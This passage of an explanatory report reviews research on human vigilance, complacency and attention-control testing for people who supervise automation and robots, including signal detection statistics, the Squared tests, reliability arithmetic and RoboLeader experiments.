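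Some of those declines may be artefacts, because people in vigilance experiments make very few false alarms. Suppose a person's d′ stays at 3 while c rises from 1 to 1.5. The true hit rate falls from .69 to .50, and the true false-alarm rate falls from about .006 to .001. With 100 non-signals in each period, the most likely number of false alarms is zero in both. The formula for d′ does not work with a rate of zero, so researchers often count half a false alarm instead. The calculated d′ then drops from about 3.1 to 2.6, although the person's ability has not changed.

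Thomson and colleagues tested for this artefact by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included creatures without four legs, which were easier to confuse with the targets. The researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these creature words, and found a rise in the threshold but no loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but agree with critics that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the literature.

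Periods of inattention can cause a similar error. In the earlier example, monitor A caught 80% of failures and wrongly stopped 10% of sound actions. If A looks away for a fifth of the watch and does nothing during that time, these rates fall to 64% and 8%. The calculated d′ then falls from 2.12 to 1.76, and c rises from 0.22 to 0.52. A's judgement while looking has not changed, but A now appears less able to tell failures from sound actions and more reluctant to intervene.

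Researchers can partly separate these possibilities by varying how strong the signals are. Someone whose attention has lapsed will miss even obvious signals, whereas someone who has lost sensitivity will mainly miss faint ones. The first study to use this method found a loss of sensitivity, a higher threshold and more lapses. Later studies found good evidence only for the higher threshold and the lapses, although sensitivity may still fall in some tasks.

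The cause of missed signals matters to an employer because an instruction or feedback might be enough to correct a threshold for responding that has become too strict. Lapses of attention are closer to what a test of attention control is supposed to measure. Many studies report only the detection rate, and *Beyond detection rate* points out that this conceals changes in people's readiness to respond.

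### Complacency

Automation is usually right, which gives the people watching it another reason to stop looking. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) studied this in 24 adults who had three tasks on one screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level, and supervised a computer that watched four meters. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of the meters went wrong. The computer usually detected and corrected the fault. If it didn't, the person had ten seconds from the start of the fault to press a key.

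For half of the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant. In every ten-minute block, it caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for some of them and 9 (56.25%) for the others. For the other half, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. All participants completed four half-hour sessions, and in the last 20 minutes the computer detected no faults. The researchers had told participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but had also told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel.

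After the fourth block, the people whose computer varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. The people whose computer had constant reliability caught far fewer. They improved when the computer stopped working, but still did worse than the other group. The two groups had done about equally well when they watched the meters without the computer's help, so the difference was probably not due to ability.

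The difference was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes but was in every later block. In a 1993 article on what appears to be the same experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh say the difference became substantial after about 20 minutes and attribute it to complacency. The 1992 report's explanation is that people who work with a device that always behaves the same way may form a fixed opinion of it early on and stop testing that opinion.

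Complacency means checking automation less than its reliability warrants, so a low detection rate doesn't prove it. Each fault lasted only ten seconds, so to catch every one, a person would have had to check the meters about every ten seconds while doing two other tasks. With the 87.5% reliable computer, only two faults in ten minutes needed a response. It might have been sensible to miss some of them in order to do better with the joystick, especially after those instructions. However, this doesn't explain why people whose computer missed seven faults in every block did no better than the 87.5% group. They also saw more failures than people with the varying-reliability computer, which missed an average of four and a half faults per block. But there were only six people at each constant reliability level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two levels.

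In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's study, people who only had to watch the meters caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. This makes sense, because they had no other task to neglect. People who are also steering and pumping fuel have to look away from those tasks to check the meters. They see the target drift as soon as they neglect the joystick, but neglecting the meters has no effect unless the computer also fails.

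Automation also helps partly because people can withdraw attention from the automated task. In another experiment in the 1992 report, the computer ran one of the three tasks at a time. People kept the target better centred while the computer ran one of the other two tasks. When the researchers asked afterwards about small irregularities they had planted in the computer's work, people reported only 25% to 50% of them, depending on the task. Some people may have noticed more but forgotten them by the end of the block.

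In these experiments the computer failed repeatedly. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) examined what happens when it fails only once in a 30-minute session. More people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both in a simple monitoring task and in a complex one done alongside other tasks. People who did the complex monitoring task by itself caught early and late failures equally well.

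People also got worse at the simple task, so competition from other tasks can't be the whole explanation. The pattern fits the idea that both too little and too much work cause a decline, with the complex task on its own falling in between, but this interpretation rests on three conditions. Each person also faced only one failure, so the experiment provides very little evidence about which individuals monitor well.

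### Three displays of unequal reliability

A supervisor of several agents also has to decide which one to watch. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Each person did the task under both low and high workload while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

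People failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A likely reason is that a false alarm gives the person something to check, whereas they must find a miss unaided. RoboLeader's two faults differed in the same way. A score that combines both kinds of failure could therefore hide poor performance on the harder kind. For example, someone who searches poorly could catch 80% of failures, the same as someone who searches well, if most of the failures they faced were false alarms.

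People caught fewer failures when the workload was high. The automation's reliability made little difference to how well they detected failures, and they divided their gaze almost equally among the three displays throughout the experiment. Dividing their gaze this way was inefficient because, if each display had the same number of events, the display with 70% reliability would produce six failures for every one on the display with 95% reliability.

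Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people trust a group of automated displays as a whole by default, instead of judging each one separately. That fits the 1992 experiment, where people whose computer was a constant 56% reliable monitored it no better than those whose computer was 87.5% reliable. But people could also look equally at all three displays without any particular opinion about the automation, either because they hadn't learned which one failed most often or because they scanned from one to the next out of habit.

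If most people divide their attention evenly among the agents, an employer might do better to label each agent with its failure rate than to look for people who can work out the rates themselves. A test would be more useful for finding people who change where they look once they know the rates.

### Quiet work outside the laboratory

In the clock and meter experiments, each person watched for at most two hours, split into half-hour sessions in the meter experiments. Most working shifts are much longer, but boredom may affect performance before a shift ends. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that people's minds wander more often after only 20 minutes of supervising automation, and that their responses are slower, more variable and less accurate when their minds wander. Over a whole shift, time of day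 and lack of sleep, which Hemmerich and colleagues list as influences on vigilance, could add to the effect.

It is less clear how closely a working shift resembles Mackworth's clock. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that experimenters create the decline by forcing people to watch something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of people reading mammograms in which the ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall over time, perhaps because a missed cancer matters more than a missed skip of the clock's pointer. But they also cite studies of automated driving and military surveillance in which detection did get worse, so higher stakes evidently don't always prevent the decline.

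People at work can also do things they couldn't do in a laboratory, such as chatting or making tea. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 experienced British rail signallers who used automation that set train routes. The signallers watched the automation and stepped in when they disagreed with a decision or expected a bad one. The researchers made 24 observations of 90 minutes each, at eight workstations in four signalling centres, and every five seconds recorded what the signaller was doing.

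| Share of the 90 minutes | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitoring | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Quiet time (away from the desk or doing something unrelated) | 22% | 4% | 66% |

Most of the signallers' quiet periods at the desk were short, about 20 seconds on average, and nobody left the workstation for as long as three minutes. Signallers sat back for more than half of their monitoring time, but they often intervened straight afterwards, so they were still noticing things in that position. Those who monitored less had more quiet time, so talking to a colleague seems to have replaced some of their monitoring.

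The researchers observed each workstation three times, at the same time of day and with the same timetable. Monitoring still varied so much that they thought it depended more on the individual than on the workstation. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations they published for each workstation supports this. Differences between workstations account for only about one fifth of the variance in monitoring time, and differences between observations at the same workstation account for the rest.

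This variation is encouraging for predicting monitoring from a test, but some of it comes from the day and not the person. Of the three signallers observed twice, one behaved almost identically both times. Another behaved differently, but trains were disrupted during one of the observations. The third intervened far more on one day than on the other, at the same workstation and with no reported problems on either day. A test score can't predict how one person's monitoring varies from day to day, so an employer would need to observe each signaller several times and average the results.

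The study also doesn't show which signallers were better at the job, because the researchers didn't count missed failures. A signaller who watched for 16% of the time might have been neglecting the trains or might have known exactly when to look. Signallers with a lot of quiet time were more likely to say the automation was easy to understand, and those who intervened less were more likely to say they understood how it worked. With 19 questionnaire statements and three kinds of activity to compare, a few such differences would appear by chance. Still, they are a reason not to treat monitoring time as a measure of skill, or to assume that every signaller who reads a newspaper at the workstation is complacent.

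### What a test has to predict

A test for choosing monitors should predict how many rare failures a person will catch late in a watch, while other work competes for attention. Measuring performance under easier conditions could be misleading. When people have only the meters to watch, nearly everyone may do well, leaving few differences for a test to predict. Even with all three tasks, ten minutes was too short to show a reliable difference between the constant and varying groups. A researcher who stopped at ten minutes might find a test that predicts how quickly people learn the controls.

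It is more practical to predict how well people perform late in the watch, using several late periods for each person, than to predict how much each person declines, because individual decline is very hard to measure. Mackworth's clock gave 18 signals every half-hour. If a person's true hit rate falls from .85 in the first half-hour to .75 in the last, the standard error of the observed change is about .13, larger than the true change of .10. Averaging over many people can reveal the decline, but an individual's change score will be mostly noise. Hemmerich and colleagues also report that the smooth curves researchers fit to groups often describe individuals poorly.

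Experiments also tend to use frequent failures. Somon and colleagues gave their simulator a 40% error rate to collect enough brain recordings, and the displays in Foroughi's experiment were wrong between 5% and 30% of the time. A short vigilance test or complacency questionnaire might predict who catches failures at these rates but be of little use when failures happen once a month.

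## Choosing the cognitive tests

Psychologists usually measure attention control by giving people a task in which something irrelevant suggests the wrong answer. In the Stroop task, the word BLUE might appear in red, and the person has to name the colour and ignore the word. In the flanker task, the person says which way the middle arrow in a row is pointing and ignores the arrows beside it. In the Simon task, an arrow pointing left might appear on the right of the screen, and the person has to respond to its direction and ignore its position. Almost everybody is slower when the irrelevant part conflicts with the right answer. The tasks are therefore useful for studying distraction, but they rank people poorly, and researchers have put considerable effort into replacing them.

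### What the test-taker does

*Nature and measurement of attention control* (Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues, 2023) introduced three short replacements called Stroop Squared, Flanker Squared and Simon Squared. Each adds a second conflict, because the possible answers can be misleading too. In Stroop Squared, the word RED might appear in blue above two possible answers, RED and BLUE. The person has to click the answer whose meaning matches the colour of the top word, so the correct answer here is BLUE, even if it is printed in red. In Flanker Squared, the person looks at the outer arrows of the top row and clicks the answer whose middle arrow points the same way. In Simon Squared, the person clicks the word LEFT or RIGHT to match the direction of an arrow, ignoring where on the screen the arrow and the words appear.

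In each test, the person practises for 30 seconds and then has 90 seconds to score as many points as possible. They gain a point for each correct answer and lose one for each wrong answer, so someone who guesses will score about zero. Each test takes less than three minutes with instructions, runs in a web browser and is free.

The antisaccade test creates a conflict over where to look. The person watches a cross in the centre of the screen until an asterisk flashes on one side. A letter, either Q or O, then appears on the other side for a tenth of a second before symbols cover it. People tend to look towards a flash, and anyone who does will probably miss the letter. In the version Burgoyne and colleagues used, people did this 72 times in about eight minutes, and their score was the proportion of letters they identified. Unlike the Squared tests, the antisaccade test does not favour people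 who click quickly, although it may favour those who take in a letter quickly.

Operation Span measures working memory capacity. The person checks whether a simple sum is correct, sees a letter to remember, and repeats this with new sums and letters before recalling all the letters in order. Symmetry Span, which the Wing pilots took, uses patterns and the positions of squares instead of sums and letters. Supervising robots also involves remembering one thing while working on another, which is an argument for using these tests. However, a low score is hard to interpret, because the person might have forgotten the letters or been unable to keep their mind on them while doing the sums.

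The pilots' other test, Paper Folding, is a spatial test. The person sees drawings of a sheet of paper being folded and punched with a hole, then picks the drawing that shows the sheet unfolded. Paper Folding is closer to working with maps and cameras than a Stroop test is, and in the Army's RoboLeader experiments, people with higher spatial scores enlarged the robots' video more often. But nothing in the test distracts the person, and there is little reason to expect it to predict who will catch a mistake in a written document.

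### Why subtracting two scores loses reliability

Researchers usually score the original Stroop, flanker and Simon tasks by subtracting a person's average response time on trials without a conflict from their average on trials with one. This is meant to isolate the effect of the conflict, because someone who is slow at everything will be slow on both kinds of trial. But the subtraction removes most of the real differences between people and keeps all the noise in both averages.

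Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people, not from chance. If the two parts of a test vary equally, then:

reliability of the difference = (mean reliability of the two parts − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

According to Burgoyne and colleagues, each part of the Stroop task typically has a reliability of about .90, and the two parts correlate at about .80. The reliability of the difference between the two scores is then (.90 − .80)/(1 − .80) = .50.

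Suppose each part has a variance of 1, of which .10 is noise, and the two parts correlate at .80. Subtracting one part from the other leaves a variance of 1 + 1 − (2 × .80) = .40, because people who are slow on one kind of trial are usually slow on the other, and subtracting removes the slowness they share. The noise in one part is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it adds up to .20. That is half of the remaining variance, so the difference has a reliability of .50. If each part had a reliability of .80 instead of .90, the difference would have a reliability of zero.

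Burgoyne and colleagues write that with a reliability of .50, only 25% of the variance reflects the ability of interest. This appears to be a mistake. Reliability is already a share of variance and does not need squaring, so the correct figure is 50%, which is still poor. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, people took the original tasks twice, about six months apart on average, and their two scores correlated at .46 on the Stroop task and only .23 on the flanker task.

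### How unreliable scores hide a correlation

Psychologists call the weakening of a correlation by noise attenuation. Its size depends on the reliability of both the test and the criterion:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose attention control and monitoring skill truly correlate at .50, and the reliability is .90 for the test and .40 for the monitoring score. The observed correlation will be .50 × √(.90 × .40) = .30. The test then accounts for 9% of the variance in the monitoring score instead of 25%.

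In the earlier example with five failures per person, the hit rate had a reliability of .25. If the true correlation were .50, a Stroop difference score with a reliability of .50 would correlate with the hit rate at about .18. Using a test with a reliability of .95 instead would raise the correlation to .24. Keeping the Stroop score but recording fifty failures per person would raise it to about .31, so a researcher who can improve only one of the two measures should probably start with the monitoring score.

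Researchers can also estimate what a correlation would be without the noise by giving several tests of the same ability and analysing only what the tests have in common, which they call a latent factor. Correlations between latent factors are useful for comparing theories, but an employer choosing between applicants has only the noisy scores, which predict less well.

### What the Squared tests gain and lose

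The Squared tests avoid the subtraction problem by counting all the points a person scores, whether or not the trial contained a conflict. They are very reliable within a session. Burgoyne and colleagues compared people's scores on odd- and even-numbered trials and found reliabilities from .93 to .97 across two studies.

This shows only that people perform consistently within the same 90 seconds. An employer needs to know whether the person who scores highest today would also score highest next month. When 290 to 311 people repeated the tests after an average of 32 days, the correlations between their two scores were .75 for Simon Squared, .74 for Flanker Squared and .53 for Stroop Squared. The Stroop Squared correlation is barely higher than the .46 for the original Stroop task, whose sessions were much further apart. A smaller group took the tests a third time, at home, about two months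 later, and their scores correlated with their second scores at .46 to .55.

Average scores hardly changed between the first and second attempts, so a second try should not give an applicant much advantage. But the people in the study had little reason to practise between sessions, whereas a job applicant could download the tests and practise for hours.

Because the Squared tests do not use subtraction, their scores also reflect the differences in general speed that subtraction was supposed to remove. In the online study, people answered an average of 61 trials on Simon Squared and scored about 57 points, which implies only about two errors each. Their scores therefore depended mostly on how quickly they worked. Accuracy mattered more in the other two tests, where the same calculation gives about five errors in roughly 40 trials.

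A score can also be reliable without being useful. The same laboratory had previously developed a flanker test that gave people less time after correct answers and more time after mistakes. Its reliability within a session was .89 in both of the 2023 studies. But it correlated close to zero with most of the other tests, and Burgoyne and colleagues dropped it from their main analyses.

### Whether self-ratings can replace the tests

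A questionnaire such as the Attentional Control Scale, which asks people how good their attention is, would be easier to use than cognitive tests. It needs no special equipment, and people can draw on years of experience when they answer it. *Attention control*, a study of anxiety and depression, describes the scale's two components as focusing (which includes concentrating and resisting distraction) and shifting (which includes switching flexibly between tasks).

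People's answers to questionnaires about their attentional control don't seem to agree with their performance on cognitive tests. Todd, Notebaert and Clarke (2022), in *The association between self-report and behavioural measure of attentional control*, gave 207 people a questionnaire and an antisaccade test and found no relationship between the scores. Quigley, in *Measuring Attentional Control Ability or Beliefs*, tested 125 students and found no significant correlation between questionnaire scores and performance on either an antisaccade test or tests of working memory. Williams, Rau and colleagues had noted earlier, in *On the Validity of Self-Report Assessment of Cognitive Abilities*, that researchers commonly used such questionnaires although nobody had convincingly linked them to cognitive performance.

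Attenuation from measurement error probably can't explain these results. If the questionnaire and the antisaccade test both had a reliability of about .87, as the antisaccade test did in Burgoyne's studies, a true correlation of .50 would appear as about .43. A study of 207 people would almost certainly have detected a correlation that large.

Quigley found that people who rated their attention highly had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression, whereas test performance was unrelated to either. She suggests that the questionnaire may measure what people believe about their attention rather than how good it is. It could still predict some things about monitoring, since a person who expects to be distracted might check the robots more often. The antisaccade test is also limited, because a person could do well on it and still be right that their mind wanders during a long shift. But an employer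 who wants to measure attention control shouldn't substitute the questionnaire for a test, especially as applicants can easily tell which answers make them look good.

### Working memory or attention control

People who do well on working memory tests tend to do well at many complex tasks. Randall Engle, whose laboratory at Georgia Tech developed the Squared tests, has long argued that this is mainly because working memory tests also measure attention control. Pak, McLaughlin and Engle (2023), in *The Relevance of Attention Control, Not Working Memory, in Human Factors*, apply this argument to the design of equipment and jobs. They say that working memory tests mix storage with controlled attention, which makes it hard to know how to act on a correlation between test scores and performance. For example, a written log might help operators who miss failures because they forget what each robot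 was doing, but it could be one more distraction for operators who miss failures because they are easily distracted.

*Beyond Working Memory Capacity* (Lee and Engle, 2026) reviews the evidence for this view. In a 1999 study, Engle and colleagues measured working memory, short-term memory and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Working memory still predicted fluid intelligence after they accounted for short-term memory, but short-term memory did not predict it after they accounted for working memory. Working memory tests add a competing task to plain memorising, so Engle concluded that the ability to deal with that competition was what predicted fluid intelligence.

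The review also describes experiments in which people listened to one voice and ignored another. People with low working memory capacity were more likely to notice their own name in the ignored voice. When researchers told people to monitor both voices, those with high capacity were more likely to notice their name. This reversal fits the idea that people with high capacity are better at directing attention where the task requires it, and is difficult to explain by how much they can store. That ability would also be useful to someone supervising several robots.

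Lee and Engle cite a 2022 review in which Draheim and colleagues attributed the continued emphasis on working memory partly to habit and partly to the poor quality of older attention tests. However, several studies have found that storage itself predicts reasoning. Lee and Engle reply that the attention tests in some of these studies were too narrow. Results from their own laboratory are also consistent with a role for storage. In Burgoyne's online study, the latent factors for working memory and fluid intelligence correlated at .63. The correlation fell to .40 after the researchers accounted for the Squared tests, and to .24 when they used other attention tests instead. Attention control may therefore explain only part of the relationship.

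Klaus Oberauer's *The Meaning of Attention Control* (2024) raises a more basic problem. Explaining fluid intelligence by attention control would be progress only if researchers understood attention control better than fluid intelligence, and he doesn't think they do. Some definitions treat attention as what a person controls, while others treat it as what does the controlling, which leaves open how it does so. Oberauer argues that the two meanings largely converge when spelled out, and he defines attention control as the ability to prioritize whatever is relevant to the person's current goal, so that they think and act as they intend.

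This definition excludes deciding which robot to watch, which is part of supervising several robots. An operator who intends to watch the robot nearest a hazard, but keeps looking at a livelier video, has failed to control attention. If the operator instead decides to watch the wrong robot and does so without distraction, the decision is poor but attention control has not failed. Oberauer's distinction between controlled and distracted attention does not apply until the operator has decided. Even a perfect test of attention control, in his sense, could therefore fail to predict how well a person chooses between robots.

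Oberauer also explains that the flanker task is harder to interpret than it looks, because preparing for the task helps to make the outer letters distracting. In one version, people press one button if the middle letter is A or U and another if it is M or H. If the display is MAM, the outer letters prompt the wrong response, but only because the person has prepared to respond to M.

Even Engle's laboratory describes attention control in different ways. Burgoyne and colleagues say that a single factor can represent differences in the ability, while Lee and Engle say it is not unitary and has at least three parts: maintaining a goal, resolving interference and disengaging from information that is no longer relevant. These claims are compatible if the parts are closely related, but a researcher then needs to say which part a given test measures. Other researchers doubt there is a common ability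 at all. Psychonomic Society's *How attentional control got too much attention* describes a reanalysis of several data sets that found no coherent attention control factor after allowing for measurement error and for people's different trade-offs between speed and accuracy.

The Squared tests correlate with one another at about .50, but they also share a scoring system and a time limit, so the correlation need not come from attention control. In the laboratory study, the latent factor for the Squared tests correlated at .77 with the one for other attention tests, .76 with processing speed and .71 with fluid intelligence. These figures strengthen the concern, because one would expect a larger gap between the first and the other two if the Squared tests mainly measured attention control.

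### Predicting performance on several tasks at once

An employer might not mind what a test measures as long as it predicts performance. Researchers have studied how well cognitive tests predict laboratory multitasking, in which people do several small tasks on one screen. *Cognitive predictors of a common multitasking ability* (Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, 2016) analysed data from 534 young adults who took tests of working memory, attention control and fluid intelligence. Working memory and fluid intelligence accounted for more of the variance in multitasking than attention control did. But when Redick and colleagues separated working memory into components, they found that storage capacity and attention control together fully accounted for its relationship with multitasking. This supports Engle's claim that working memory tests partly measure attention control, but storage capacity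 also contributed to the relationship.

Attention control played a larger role in Burgoyne's laboratory study. The participants were students and other young adults in Atlanta, 327 of whom completed at least four sessions. Their multitasking scores came from three programs. SynWin combines arithmetic, memory search, and watching and listening for signals. The Foster Multitask combines arithmetic and remembering words with two visual monitoring tasks. In Control Tower, people substitute symbols for one another while dealing with interruptions such as clearing aircraft to land. The Squared tests alone accounted for 75.6% of the variance in a latent multitasking factor, compared with 55.8% for the antisaccade and two other attention tests.

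Other abilities that the Squared tests also measure could account for much of that 75.6%. Burgoyne and colleagues therefore estimated how much each ability contributed with the others held constant. The contributions below are standardised, so .57 means that a rise of one standard deviation in fluid intelligence goes with a rise of .57 standard deviations in multitasking.

| Contribution to multitasking | With the Squared tests | With other attention tests |
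|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | .57 | .56 |
| Attention control | .32 | .23 |
| Processing speed | .20 | .36 |
| Working memory capacity | .07 (not significant) | −.01 (not significant) |

Fluid intelligence contributed most in both analyses, so the results don't support treating attention control as the main ability behind multitasking. Attention control made its own contribution, but with the other attention tests this was smaller than the contribution of speed. The four abilities together accounted for about 99% or 100% of the variance in the multitasking factor. This doesn't imply that an individual's score could be predicted almost perfectly, because the factor excludes noise and whatever is specific to each program.

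Better attention tests could explain the difference from Redick's results, but so could speed, since the Squared tests and the multitasking programs all reward working quickly.

### Whether it is just speed

If the Squared tests work by measuring how well people resolve conflicts, scores on trials with more conflict should predict other abilities better. Burgoyne and colleagues checked this and found no clear pattern, as one would expect if the tests mainly measured speed. However, the trial types were mixed, so people had to keep the rule in mind throughout, and even an easy trial may have required attention control.

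Engle's laboratory argues instead that people are faster because they control their attention well. Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues studied this with the inspection time task in *Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive* (2025). Two vertical lines appear briefly, and the person says which is longer. The comparison is easy, but the lines appear for less and less time until the person can no longer compare them accurately. Because people can take as long as they like to answer, many researchers consider this one of the purest measures of mental speed.

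Tsukahara and colleagues found that attention control statistically explained the correlation between inspection time and fluid intelligence. Attention control and inspection time were still related after the researchers accounted for other measures of speed. Both predicted how much people's accuracy declined when they had to sustain attention, whereas the other speed measures did not. This last result is the most relevant to monitoring automation because it suggests that attention tests can predict something about performance over time that ordinary speed tests don't. But the study didn't try to change people's attention, through training or otherwise, so it can't establish that better attention control causes faster processing.

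Martin, Mashburn and Engle (2020) provide some further evidence that attention control is more than speed or reasoning. They gave 171 people tests of attention control, fluid intelligence and speed, along with practice versions of the test battery that the U.S. military uses for selection. Attention control improved the prediction of multitasking beyond what the other tests achieved together.

### What an extra test adds

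An employer can compare the tests more directly using the raw scores. The first three and last four rows below come from Burgoyne's laboratory study. The row for all three Squared tests is calculated from the published correlations, with each test weighted equally. In the number series test, people have five minutes to find the next number in each of 15 sequences. In digit comparison, they spend two 30-second periods judging whether pairs of number strings are identical.

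| Correlation with multitasking score | SynWin | Foster Multitask | Control Tower, main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop Squared | .42 | .42 | .39 |
| Flanker Squared | .49 | .54 | .35 |
| Simon Squared | .47 | .65 | .51 |
| All three Squared tests | .56 | .66 | .51 |
| Antisaccade | .37 | .38 | .30 |
| Symmetry Span | .37 | .34 | .28 |
| Number series | .58 | .63 | .54 |
| Digit comparison | .52 | .58 | .52 |

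One five-minute reasoning test predicted multitasking about as well as all three Squared tests together, although its reliability was only .73, the lowest in the table. Digit comparison, with one minute of scored work, predicted it nearly as well. This may be partly because SynWin and the Foster Multitask include arithmetic, which favors people who are good with numbers.

The employer also needs to know the incremental validity of the Squared tests, which is how much variance they explain beyond the tests already in use. A rough calculation from the same published correlations gives the following:

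| Variance explained | SynWin | Foster Multitask | Control Tower, main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number series and digit comparison | 44% | 52% | 40% |
| With the three Squared tests added | 48% | 60% | 43% |

The Squared tests add about two to seven percentage points. That could be worth ten minutes of an applicant's time, but it is far less than a reader might infer from the 75.6% figure. The gains would probably shrink a little in a new group, because the best weights for one group are rarely the best for another.

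A test of placekeeping, the ability to carry out a series of steps in order without skipping or repeating any, may also help. In a study of 404 people (Burgoyne, Hambrick and Altmann, 2020), placekeeping accounted for 11% of the variance in multitasking, and it added to the prediction from working memory, fluid intelligence or perceptual speed. An operator who has to interrupt one robot's repair to deal with another might need this ability to return to the right step.

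None of these multitasking programs closely resembles supervising automation. People worked on them for only five or ten minutes at a time and did most of the tasks themselves. Working fast helps with such tasks, but it may not help with watching automation that rarely fails.

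## What the tests predict in simulated control of several vehicles

Simulated robots and drones are closer to the real job than the multitasking programs are. But participants may need an hour of training, and studies have usually included only a few dozen people. Many studies also measured attention control only by questionnaire, and questionnaire answers are a poor guide to performance on attention tests. Spatial ability has the best record as a predictor in these studies, although it doesn't always predict performance.

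### Spatial ability and finding targets

In the first RoboLeader experiment, 30 people searched for ten armed insurgents and ten roadside bombs, using four robots in one mission and eight in the other. They took two spatial tests beforehand (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010, *RoboLeader*). In the Cube Comparison Test, people have three minutes to judge whether each of 21 pairs of drawings shows the same cube turned round. The Spatial Orientation Test has 32 questions about directions, which people answer by imagining that they face another way. Participants also rated their attentional control on a 21-item questionnaire.

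People with higher combined spatial scores found more insurgents and more bombs. The published statistics imply that, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis, spatial ability accounted for about 20% of the variance in insurgents found and 29% in bombs found, equivalent to correlations of about .45 and .54. Both estimates are rough because they come from only 30 people. The true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about .1 to .7.

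The attention questionnaire did not significantly predict how many targets people found or how many awareness questions they answered correctly. It accounted for about 22% of the variance in workload ratings, the other self-report measure. Spatial ability didn't predict awareness either.

The earlier correlation of .448 between spatial ability and clicking on the robots' videos came from this experiment. Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of clicks and the number of targets found, so the extra clicking doesn't seem to explain the result, even though opening more videos gives someone more chances to see a target. They think people with high spatial ability scan the videos more effectively, which a count of clicks wouldn't measure.

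### Attention control and the side tasks

*Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) appears to describe the forty-person experiment that gave operators advice prone to either false alarms or misses, at 60% or 90% reliability. Operators with higher spatial ability did better at finding targets and editing routes, the two tasks that needed the most visual scanning. Attentional control mattered most for the secondary tasks, which were resetting the gauges and answering recorded questions. Operators rated their own attentional control, according to *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny), the Army's report on the study.

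One explanation is that people maintain their performance on the task they consider most important. Two operators may find the same number of insurgents while only one has enough attention left for the gauges. The gauge task may be the more relevant criterion for predicting monitoring, because operators must notice that a gauge has drifted out of range while they are busy elsewhere. Catching a stuck robot requires a similar ability.

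The experiment provides less evidence about whether attention control matters more with one kind of bad advice than with another. Its forty participants were divided among four versions of RoboLeader, and about ten people per version is too few to compare correlations between versions.

### Three vehicles and three levels of automation

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, varied how many tasks RoboLeader helped with. Thirty people each commanded a simulated convoy made up of a robot vehicle, a drone and the crewed vehicle they were supposed to be riding in. They changed the convoy's route when hazards appeared and watched camera views of their surroundings for armed civilians and vehicles. In one mission they also had to keep the vehicles the right distance apart by pausing and restarting them. In another,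 RoboLeader handled the spacing, and in a third it also proposed new routes. The researchers varied which level of help went with each mission.

| Average per mission | No help | Spacing automated | Spacing and route proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Awareness questions correct | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload rating | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

People found more targets with either kind of help than without it, and their workload ratings fell at each step. Awareness did not differ significantly.

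Wright and colleagues divided the participants at the median on each test and compared the two halves. Low scorers on the Spatial Orientation Test found more targets each time RoboLeader did more. High scorers found the most when RoboLeader handled only the spacing, and fell back to about the low scorers' level when it also proposed routes. The gap in awareness was largest without RoboLeader's help, when high scorers answered 84% of the 75 questions correctly and low scorers 57%. With its help, the low scorers nearly caught up. The Cube Comparison Test predicted neither targets found nor awareness, so "spatial ability" may be too broad a label for whatever helped.

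If this pattern is real, an employer who automates route planning has less reason to select people for spatial ability. Wright and colleagues suggest that full automation may even harm skilled operators' performance, because the task no longer holds their attention. But in the 2010 experiment, people with high spatial ability found slightly more bombs when they had RoboLeader, and those with low ability did not seem to benefit. This opposite pattern was not significant (p = .12), so the two experiments don't flatly contradict each other, but they don't agree on who gains from the automation.

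The 13 participants who said they played action games daily or weekly answered more awareness questions correctly than the other 17, and gaming accounted for about 14% of the variance in awareness (p = .042). Wright and colleagues cite an earlier RoboLeader experiment in which experienced gamers also had better awareness. In the convoy, the frequent players looked more often at the pictures from the drone and the robot vehicle, which the others neglected. But time spent looking at the drone's pictures did not predict awareness, so this habit may not explain the players' better scores. People who choose action games may also differ from others in unmeasured ways. Applicants asked about their gaming could also exaggerate it.

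The researchers also conclude that people who rated their attentional control highly benefited from more automation while the others did not. This conclusion rests mainly on pupil size, so it is limited evidence that the questionnaire predicts who can make use of an automated assistant. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort. In the high-rating half, they were largest without help and shrank as RoboLeader did more, while in the low-rating half they stayed about the same. Wright and colleagues think the low-rating group was working at full capacity at every level of automation.

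The evidence for this is weak. The difference in pattern between the two halves was not statistically significant (p = .106). People's workload ratings should have shown the same difference but did not (p = .860), and they were not lower overall in the high-rating half, although they had been in 2010. Pupil size did not correlate with workload ratings or awareness at any level of automation, and it can also increase when someone is interested. The low-rating half also had smaller pupils throughout, which is odd if they were working at their limit. The report gives no result for attentional control and targets found, so "benefited" here means less apparent effort, not better performance.

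### What median splits and small groups do

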